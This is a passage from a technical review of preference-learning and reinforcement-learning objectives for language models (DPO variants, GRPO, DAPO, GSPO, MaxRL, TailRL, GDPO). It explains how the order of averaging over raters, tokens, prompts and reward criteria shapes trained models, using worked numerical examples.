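| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
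| PLC-DPO, an earlier method | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO lost quality as the share of reversed votes grew. But these win rates don't show that the methods help by finding the wrong votes. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO even though it spread its corrections evenly over reversed and correct votes, and both methods beat ordinary DPO even when nobody had reversed any votes. RW-DPO found only about 30% of the reversed votes and also reduced the weight of 11–13% of the correct ones.

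A single vote gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues show that if correct and reversed votes are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows the true gap will misclassify a vote with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.25% for a gap of 6. An algorithm can therefore identify only votes that contradict a strong preference, and a small minority's votes look the same. If 1% of raters used screen readers and everyone else strongly preferred tables, the method could treat the minority's votes as mistakes. If it gave them a weight of zero, it would count them as votes for tables.

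Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an adversary who chooses which votes to reverse, and they limit the possible damage without trying to find the reversed votes. When a policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features of a response, up to a normalising term, a vote for the first response pulls the parameters by β(1 − q)v, and a vote for the second pulls them by −βqv. Here v is the difference between the features of the two responses, and q is the probability that the model gives to the first. Reversing a vote therefore changes the pull by βv, whatever the model has learned so far.

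The developer can thus calculate every vote's possible influence before training. If an adversary can reverse at most K votes, one version of the defence removes the K comparisons with the largest influence, and another gradually reduces the weight of such comparisons. However, the most influential comparisons are between the most different responses, such as a table and plain text. Removing them could discard the pairs that show what a minority needs, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

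### Modelling each rater's bias

A developer who knows who cast each vote can model raters' biases instead of looking for wrong votes. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a number to DPO for each rater, which measures how much that rater favours an attribute the developer has declared irrelevant, such as length. If a rater has bias b and only the first response has the attribute, the probability that the rater chooses the first response becomes σ(Δ + b). The policy learns only Δ, the part of the gap between the responses that raters share.

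In one test, every response ended with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and 60 simulated raters had built-in biases towards some names. In the smaller of two models, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO raised it to about 0.55. Across both models and both attributes, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. Training for the worst-off group of raters removed only 4–18%, because it addresses differences between groups, not a bias they share.

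The order of averaging affected these results too. On the racial attribute, a third of the raters were biased in the opposite direction. The average bias was 1.13, but the combined votes corresponded to a bias of only 0.70, and BA-DPO's estimate of the shared bias was 0.62–0.68. The rest of the bias stayed in the policy, so in the smaller model, the version of the method with one bias for all raters removed 81% of the racial shift, compared with 89% of the gender shift.

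With the 227 real raters of MultiPref, DPO made the smaller model's responses 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. This result is harder to interpret because some longer responses are better.

Votes can't show how much of raters' shared preference for an attribute is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every rater's bias toward the attribute falls by some amount and the attribute's contribution to quality rises by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same. The votes therefore determine only how much raters' biases differ from one another.

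In the running example, suppose the developer declares tables to be the attribute. The votes show that the majority's bias towards tables is 7 points higher than the minority's, but the overall level is up to the developer:

| Treatment of tables | Learned gap | How often the policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.345 | 41.5% |
| All preferences about tables are bias | 0 | 50% |
| Biases average zero over all raters | +0.4 | 59.9% |

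The last row reproduces average reward, because the model fits each rater before averaging. BA-DPO's default resembles the middle row, since it leaves the attribute about as common as it was in the reference policy. Ferrara and colleagues say the choice is normative. It would be strange to call the screen-reader users' preference a bias, because they need what they prefer.

### Whom screening removes

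Developers can also remove unreliable raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether answers express preferences at all before combining them. One rater in a public dataset scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, 100 raters judged how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

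When Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in the harm dataset by consistency, the less consistent half was more permissive, giving harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore make a model more cautious. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing them changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but they don't show how they got this figure. In their simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

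Their measure of consistency may explain part of this pattern. For each type of harm, it divides the variance of a rater's scores by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons a 95 looks very consistent, while one who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions looks less consistent. Asking raters the same question twice would be a better test of consistency.

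Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency, so in this dataset screening out inconsistent raters would not obviously target a particular group. Screening by those traits would not find the inconsistent raters either.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds 5–10% to the cost. They warn that repetition can't detect raters who interpret a word like "helpful" differently but consistently. It can't detect a consistent hostile rater either.

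Which raters a screen removes depends on what it tests. Suppose 10% of comparisons resemble the running example, and on the rest each rater agrees with the majority label 80% of the time. Across all comparisons, majority raters agree with that label 79% of the time and screen-reader users 72%. With enough votes per rater to estimate these rates accurately, a developer who required 75% agreement would remove every screen-reader user, and A's share of the votes would fall from 0.415 to 0.269.

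A test based on repeated questions about tables would do the opposite. Majority raters, who care little about tables, would contradict themselves 39% of the time, while screen-reader users would do so only 0.5% of the time. If this test removed half of the majority raters and none of the screen-reader users, A's share would rise to 0.512 and A would win.

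## Averaging over tokens, sampled responses and prompts

Screening and weighting determine whose judgments reach the reward. The training algorithm then takes three more averages, over tokens, sampled responses and prompts. These would affect the model even if one infallible rater had scored every response. They are easy to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Developers often use GRPO for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether a response is correct.

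### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives each one a reward r. It converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one response in eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Every token in a response gets the advantage of the whole response. The algorithm then maximises

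mean over prompts of [ (1/G) · sum over responses of (1/T) · sum over tokens of ( min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A) − β · D ) ]

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and D estimates the KL penalty at one token. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. These probabilities differ because the algorithm often makes several updates with the same responses. The function clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the probability of a token in a good response has risen by 20%, that token has no further effect on the update.

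The formula averages over tokens first, then responses, then prompts. It applies clipping before averaging over tokens, and it divides by the standard deviation, a nonlinear step, before averaging over prompts.

### Long and short responses

GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length T, so each token gets less weight in a longer response. It penalises each token of a bad 1,000-token answer a hundredth as much as each token of an equally bad 10-token answer. Among correct answers, it reinforces each token of shorter ones more.

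DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, wrote increasingly long responses during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing each response's loss by its length may be part of the reason, since longer wrong responses are penalised less per token. The paper found the same division in several open-source versions of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a model drifts towards short responses when it is mostly right and towards long ones when it is mostly wrong.

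Two fixes are common. *DAPO* (2025) adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO, the method from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divides by a constant instead. Both give every token in a group the same weight, apart from its advantage, but they weight tokens differently across groups. If one prompt's responses total 800 tokens and another's total 6,400, DAPO's formula gives each token in the first group eight times the weight of a token in the second, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally.

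*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports that the original division by length pushed a vision model to list fewer of the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and the division magnified their effect.

Pooling the tokens also has a side effect, which *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls sign-length coupling. Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 200 tokens each and six wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each. The next table adds up the size of the advantages over all tokens, after dividing as each rule specifies.

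| Rule | Weight of the correct answers | Weight of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then over responses (GRPO) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Pool all tokens (DAPO) | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Pool correct and wrong answers separately, then combine | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With pooled tokens, the update mostly moves the model away from wrong answers, because they are five times as long. The last row shows the compromise Huang and colleagues propose, which pools tokens only among answers of the same kind, then weights each kind by its number of responses.

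Whether the imbalance in the second row is a bias depends on the goal. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the exact gradient of average reward also sums over tokens, without dividing by length. If the goal is to follow that gradient, Dr. GRPO is correct to use a constant, and the balanced weights in the other rows distort the gradient. Balanced weights are then justified only if they make training more stable or accurate.

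Huang and colleagues tested this on two small models and two sets of mathematics problems, changing only the averaging rule. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Training problems and model | Per-response average | Pooled tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
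| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings. At the models' peak accuracy, its lead was smaller and it came first in only two settings, so its main benefit may be that accuracy falls less late in training. The pooled-token rule finished last in three settings, although *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries have adopted it.

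Practitioners disagree about which rule makes models ramble. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in this line of code. One drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling, which the paper attributes to pooling. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes rambling to the per-response average. Both can be right, since pooling gives long correct answers more influence and the per-response average penalizes long wrong ones less. *λ-GRPO* (2025) avoids choosing between the rules by making the preference for long or short responses a learned parameter.

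The choice may matter less for a model's eventual accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), drawing on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, concluded that how the loss is averaged and normalised mainly affects how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling, and has little effect on the ceiling itself. This finding concerns overall performance, and two models that match on it can still fail on different prompts or write at different lengths.

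### Clipping before or after averaging

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which averages the token ratios before clipping, whereas GRPO clips each token's ratio and then averages. GSPO multiplies the ratios of all T tokens, takes the T-th root, and clips the result. This geometric mean compares the probability of the whole response under the new and old policies, adjusted for length. Without the root, a change in a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and long and short responses would need different clipping limits.

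*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) (GMPO) also takes a geometric mean, but clips each token beforehand. Consider a good response with four tokens whose ratios are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1:

| Method | Result with an upper limit of 1.2 | Tokens that still affect the update | Result with an upper limit of 1.1 | Tokens that still affect the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: clip, then arithmetic mean | 1.050 | last three | 1.025 | last three |
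| GMPO: clip, then geometric mean | 1.047 | last three | 1.024 | last three |
| GSPO: geometric mean, then clip | 1.107 | all four | 1.100 | none |

The result here depends on whether clipping comes before or after averaging, and hardly at all on the kind of mean. If clipping comes first, it removes only the token that has already changed a lot, and the others still contribute to the update. If averaging comes first, clipping keeps or removes all four tokens together. With the looser limit, GSPO keeps raising the first token's probability. With the tighter limit, it discards the whole response, a weakness that *SignalReasoner* (2026) also points out.

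Averaging first can also hide a large change in a single token's probability. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest are unchanged, the geometric mean is 1.0004. A limit on the whole response would barely constrain that change, even if the token were "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The kind of mean matters when a ratio is extreme. Clipping doesn't limit a high ratio in a bad response, because it works in only one direction. With ratios of 50, 1, 1 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 13.25 and the geometric mean is 2.66. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* reports that such extreme ratios occur in GRPO training, and that its method keeps ratios in a more stable range. The method's limits, about 0.67 to 1.49, are wider than those in the table. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) treats the arithmetic and geometric means as two fixed settings of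 a more general average that can change during training.

There is some evidence that GSPO succeeds because of its clipping rather than because it weights updates by the averaged ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a version of GSPO that used the averaged ratio only for clipping, not for weighting. The learning curves of this version and full GSPO mostly overlapped. GSPO also keeps the division by length, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that the resulting bias affects training more than it does in GRPO, where good and bad responses roughly balance. The same paper notes that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO.

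### Averaging a function of the success rate

The outermost average is over prompts. Suppose every response is either correct or wrong, and let p be the policy's success rate on one prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms all maximise

mean over prompts of h(p)

and differ only in the increasing function h. This is another choice about order, because each algorithm averages over responses to get p, applies a curve, and then averages over prompts.

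REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward. On average this follows the gradient of p, so h(p) = p. Rejection sampling keeps only the correct responses and averages over those. Dividing by the number of correct responses, instead of by the number sampled, divides the gradient by p, which gives the gradient of log p.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which doesn't change the expected gradient, and divides by the standard deviation. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives the gradient of 2 · arcsin √p. Dividing by the variance instead would give the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

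The slope of h is the weight that a small improvement on a prompt receives:

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | about 2 · arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Division by the variance | about log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

The logarithm therefore gives extra weight to rare successes but not to rare failures. At the start of each change, going from 1% to 2% counts about a hundred times as much as going from 98% to 99%. A developer who cared mainly about rare failures would want the mirror image, −log(1 − p), whose weights are 1.01, 2 and 100 at success rates of 1%, 50% and 99%. By the same reasoning, its gradient averages over only the wrong responses and points away from them.

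The curve can change which of two models is better. Suppose there are two equally common prompts:

| Model | Success rates | Mean of p | Mean of log p | Mean of 2 · arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 1.57 |
| Even | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 1.47 |

REINFORCE and GRPO favour the uneven model, and rejection sampling favours the even one. Taking the logarithm after averaging over prompts would rank the two models in the same order as the plain mean.

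### What a small group of responses can teach

The weights in the table use the true value of p, but in practice the algorithm has to estimate p from a few responses. With eight responses per group, 92% of groups contain no failures at p = 0.99, and the same share contain no successes at p = 0.01. In both cases all eight rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

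For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives GRPO average weights of about 2.6, 1.9 and 2.6, instead of 10, 2 and 10. For rejection sampling, the weight at p = 0.01 falls from 100 to 7.7. DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples other prompts to replace them. This avoids wasting part of each batch, but rare failures remain as hard to find as before, because the discarded groups contributed nothing.

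Another reason GRPO's emphasis on extreme prompts is weaker than the table suggests is that the gradient of p is itself small when p is near 0 or 1. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) includes this factor, p(1 − p), in its "effective weight". GRPO's effective weight is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.10 at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, and 0.50 at p = 0.5. So GRPO gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than REINFORCE does, but still learns most from prompts that the model solves about half the time.

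*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight responses. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

### When the choice of function matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They argue that h is superfluous if a model can solve every prompt, because every increasing function is highest when p = 1 on every prompt. The model ends up at the same point whichever h is used, though the choice may change how fast it gets there.

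The argument also applies to some prompts on which p cannot reach 1. In the running example, suppose a response scores 1 when a randomly drawn rater prefers it to the other response. Then every increasing h leads to B, just as every increasing transformation Ψ of the win rate ranked B first.

It fails when prompts compete for a model's shared parameters, as they might with the uneven and even models above. It also fails if training stops early, which is normal.

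A KL penalty breaks the argument even for a model with unlimited capacity. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove this for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Maximising pass@k with a KL penalty gives the same policy as maximising p with a different penalty strength for each prompt:

effective β = β / (k · (1 − p)^(k − 1))

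where p is the success rate of the final policy. Easy prompts get a strong penalty and hard prompts a weak one. More generally, the penalised optimum satisfies

log-odds of p = log-odds of the reference policy's success rate + (slope of h at p) / β

Solving this for β = 1 gives the following success rates:

| Reference policy's success rate | Maximise p | Maximise pass@4 | Maximise log p |
|---|---|---|---|
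| 1% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 57.6% | 78.2% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Here h determines how far the policy moves on each prompt, although there is no trade-off between prompts. Pass@4 does well on the hard prompt but leaves the 1% failure rate on the easy one unchanged, because four responses will almost never all be wrong. This suits a user who can check several answers and keep the best, but not one who sees a single answer.

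### Training for rare successes

Three methods from 2026 deliberately give more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or MaxRL, aims at the logarithm. It starts from the series

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

in which (1 − p)^k is the probability that k responses all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore a sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2 and so on, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The paper proves that averaging over only the correct responses in a group of N gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. With one response per prompt the method is the same as REINFORCE, and each additional response brings the objective closer to log p. In REINFORCE, extra responses only reduce noise.

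The paper's experiments used about 50,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, its pass@k was higher than that of both the original model and the GRPO-trained one, whereas GRPO often lowered pass@k for large k. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. MaxRL can be slower at first, however. On a small fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30.

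Heckel and colleagues tried several weightings that favour hard prompts, including the 1/p weight of the logarithm. They used arithmetic puzzles to train a 3-billion-parameter model that had no previous reasoning training. Its accuracy rose from 2.5% to about 80% with these weightings, compared with 74% for GRPO. The methods performed alike up to about 74%, after which only those that favour hard prompts kept improving. The weighting made no meaningful difference on two mathematics datasets, where the models already solved 30–40% of the problems before training and few prompts had success rates just above zero.

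The two papers disagree about groups in which every response is wrong. MaxRL skips them and reports that this works better than using them. Heckel and colleagues used such groups to push the model away from its failed attempts, and found that skipping them hurt accuracy on the puzzles. But on school mathematics, where the model began by solving 1.3% of the problems, they had to skip these groups for the first 50 to 100 steps because the groups would otherwise have dominated training. Pushing the model away from failed attempts may help only once it has some successes to learn from.

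Heckel and colleagues also note that GRPO maximises a function of the average reward only if rewards take two values. No such function exists for the graded scores of a reward model. The analysis with h(p) therefore applies directly to checkable tasks and only loosely to preference training.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend the logarithm to graded rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, average reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging:

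mean over thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of log P(reward > τ)

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.5 and another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both have an average reward of 0.5. Under TailRL, the second policy scores log 0.5, or −0.69, while the first scores minus infinity because its reward never exceeds any threshold above 0.5. With a finite group of responses, the first policy's penalty is finite, but the second policy still scores higher.

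In one experiment, a model rewrote slow computer programs. Each rewrite's score was its speed-up over the original if it was correct and 0 if it was not, so copying the original scored 1.

| Method | Average reward in training | Best speed-up among 1,024 attempts, averaged over test programs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just below 1 | 0.98 times |
| RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE | just below 1 | 0.96 times |
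| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 times |

The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, and more than 98% of their programs were correct. The model trained with TailRL kept trying risky changes and wrote more incorrect programs, but it earned a much higher average reward. GRPO and RLOO had therefore failed even by the standard of average reward, and part of TailRL's advantage comes from exploring more during training. The drawback is that TailRL allows failures if the successes are good enough, which suits a programmer who can test each attempt much better than it would suit a person asking about medication.

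### Normalised rewards and the reference policy

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how the reward combines with the reference policy. In ordinary RLHF, the best policy multiplies the reference policy by an exponential of the reward and then rescales. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, studied the policies at which GRPO stops changing, ignoring clipping, and found a different rule:

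π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − x), where x = (expected advantage of y) / β

The new form comes from the penalty. GRPO's estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀) has the right average value, but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which grows quickly when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy produced. Unpopular responses therefore lose probability more slowly than they would under an exponential rule. At x = −4, GRPO's rule keeps a fifth of a response's original probability, whereas an exponential would multiply it by 0.018 before rescaling.

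Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better of two responses in a group has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this makes GRPO depend on pairwise wins, like Nash learning. In very large groups, the division has the effect of multiplying the KL penalty's strength, β, by the standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on one response.

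Their formulas for two responses give these results in the running example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1:

| Source of the reward | RLHF writes A | GRPO writes A, groups of two | GRPO writes A, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (gap of +0.4) | 59.9% | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Reward model fitted to votes (gap of −0.345) | 41.5% | 29.3% | 14.6% |

If the gap in average reward were 0.004 instead of 0.4, a model trained with RLHF would write A 50.1% of the time, but GRPO's figures would not change. Under GRPO, a near-tie between responses, which might reflect a deep division among raters, has the same effect as a large gap. The order of averaging over raters also matters. If GRPO normalised each rater's values separately before averaging, both types of rater would have equally large gaps and the majority's favourite, B, would win.

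Developers must also decide whether to subtract the KL penalty before or after the normalisation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that including the penalty in the reward makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, because the objective is linear in the reward, but does make a difference in GRPO. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. Without the penalty, their advantages are zero. If the penalty is part of the reward, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard deviation of one, however small the penalty's coefficient β is. The group then trains the model only to resemble the reference policy. At a success rate of 99%, this would happen in 92% of groups.

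Yao and colleagues tried this version on three Qwen3 models, and training collapsed every time. They propose computing the advantage from the correctness reward alone, then subtracting from each token's advantage the penalties for that token and all later ones, since an early token affects what the model writes later. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, this raised pass@16 on a 2025 mathematics competition to 45%, compared with 22% for the usual penalty and 27% for no penalty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better on the same test, 51% to 42%.

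## Combining several criteria or reward models into one score

The KL penalty is only one of the things that developers add to a reward. A response may also have separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, length or format, and the training algorithm needs a single number. The usual answer is a weighted sum. Suppose two responses have the scores below, where zero means "just acceptable" on each criterion:

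| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | log σ of the sum | Sum of the two log σ values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 5 | −2 | 3 | −0.05 | −2.13 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.13 | −0.63 |

Applying log σ after the sum can't change which response scores higher, because log σ is an increasing function, but applying it to each score before summing makes the balanced response score higher. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy would produce the lopsided response 73% of the time if it maximised the plain sum, 52% with log σ applied after the sum, and 18% with log σ applied before it.

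### Why adding logarithms acts like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed putting the curve first. They call a response good on a criterion if a rater would prefer it to some reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. If raters judge each criterion independently, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of these probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

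log P(good on every criterion) = sum over criteria of log σ(r − r_ref)

The lopsided response has a 99.3% chance of being good on helpfulness and an 11.9% chance on harmlessness, so its chance of being good on both is 11.8%. The balanced response has a 73.1% chance on each and a 53.4% chance on both. Extra helpfulness can't make up for the harm, because no probability can exceed 1. At the lopsided response's scores, one more point of harmlessness is worth about 130 times as much as one more point of helpfulness.

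The effect weakens when every score is poor. The function log σ is almost linear far below zero, so adding the transformed scores is much like adding the raw ones. Scores of (−3, −9) and (−6, −6) give totals of −12.05 and −12.00, whereas their minimums, −9 and −6, differ by three points.

The reference response matters too, because a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores have no fixed zero point. Moving the zero point doesn't change how a plain sum ranks responses, but it can change how a sum of log σ values ranks them. If the developer chose a harmlessness reference that was 4 points worse, the scores would become (5, 2) and (1, 5), and the lopsided response would win with a total of −0.13 against −0.32. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the reference at a good but achievable level, such as a chosen percentile of the original model's responses.

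They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weightings of the raw sum, however far the policy had moved from the original model. The "and" effect is the likely reason when the policy was close to the original model. Further away, the flat part of the curve also reduced the gain from extreme scores, which often reflect errors in the reward model.

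### Normalising before or after the sum

Much of the work from 2026 changes a different step. GRPO adds up the rewards for each response and then normalises the totals within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole training batch.

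Their main example has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards:

| First response | Second response | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails both | passes one | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| fails both | passes both | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| passes one | passes both | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

(Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.)

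GRPO gives all three groups the same training signal. Liu and colleagues argue that the second group should get a stronger one, because its better response passes two tests that the other response fails.

They also say that GDPO can distinguish between the responses in a group of three with equal totals, where two pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. This example is wrong because when two equally weighted rewards have the same total for every response, any increase in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other, so their normalised values cancel. GDPO can separate responses with equal totals if other responses in the group have different totals, or if there are more than two rewards.

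In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to rewards that can take any value. Under GRPO, if the other responses stay the same, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, so moving 0.1 from one criterion to another has no effect. GDPO normalises each criterion with its own mean and standard deviation, so the same move generally changes the advantage. The proposition requires at least three responses, because with two, each normalised reward is +1 or −1 whatever the size of the difference.

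### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on tool use, mathematics and programming. A selection of their results:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | responses over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
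| Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B, three rewards | tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B, three rewards | programs with bugs | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Three models were trained for mathematics with each method and tested on five benchmarks. The models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with the other method in all 15 comparisons, and were more accurate in 10. Both methods shortened answers at the expense of some accuracy on the AIME problems, where the 7B model had scored 55.4% before training.

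Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also separate the first two groups in the example. But on tool use, it left the 1.5B model unable to produce the required format.

GDPO doesn't stop a model from concentrating on the easiest reward. The 7B model learned to keep its answers short well before its accuracy improved, and cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often it exceeded the length limit. Liu and colleagues got better results with a gate, a strict form of "and" in which a wrong answer earns nothing for being short. With the gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

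Ye and colleagues found the largest effect of separate normalisation when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. They rewarded correct statements, coverage of the image and good writing. With GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the model's score on a test of accuracy and completeness rose from 43.3 to 52.0. When they summed the rewards before normalising, it fell to 38.0.

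Other projects have adopted GDPO because their rewards differ in kind. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward of −1 or 1 for correctness with a continuous reward for generating several tokens at once. *SLIC* (2026), which trains models to improve electronic circuits, gives a fixed penalty for invalid changes. This penalty could account for most of the spread in a group and hide differences between the valid designs. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies GDPO to an image generator with two rewards, one for human preference and one for following the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% higher accuracy on visual questions with GDPO than with GRPO.

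### Losing the designer's scale

Separate normalisation has a cost, because the size of a reward may be deliberate. Suppose a developer scores correctness from 0 to 1 but lets style vary by only a tenth as much:

| Response | Correctness | Style | Sum | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but elegant | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correct but plain | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0 |

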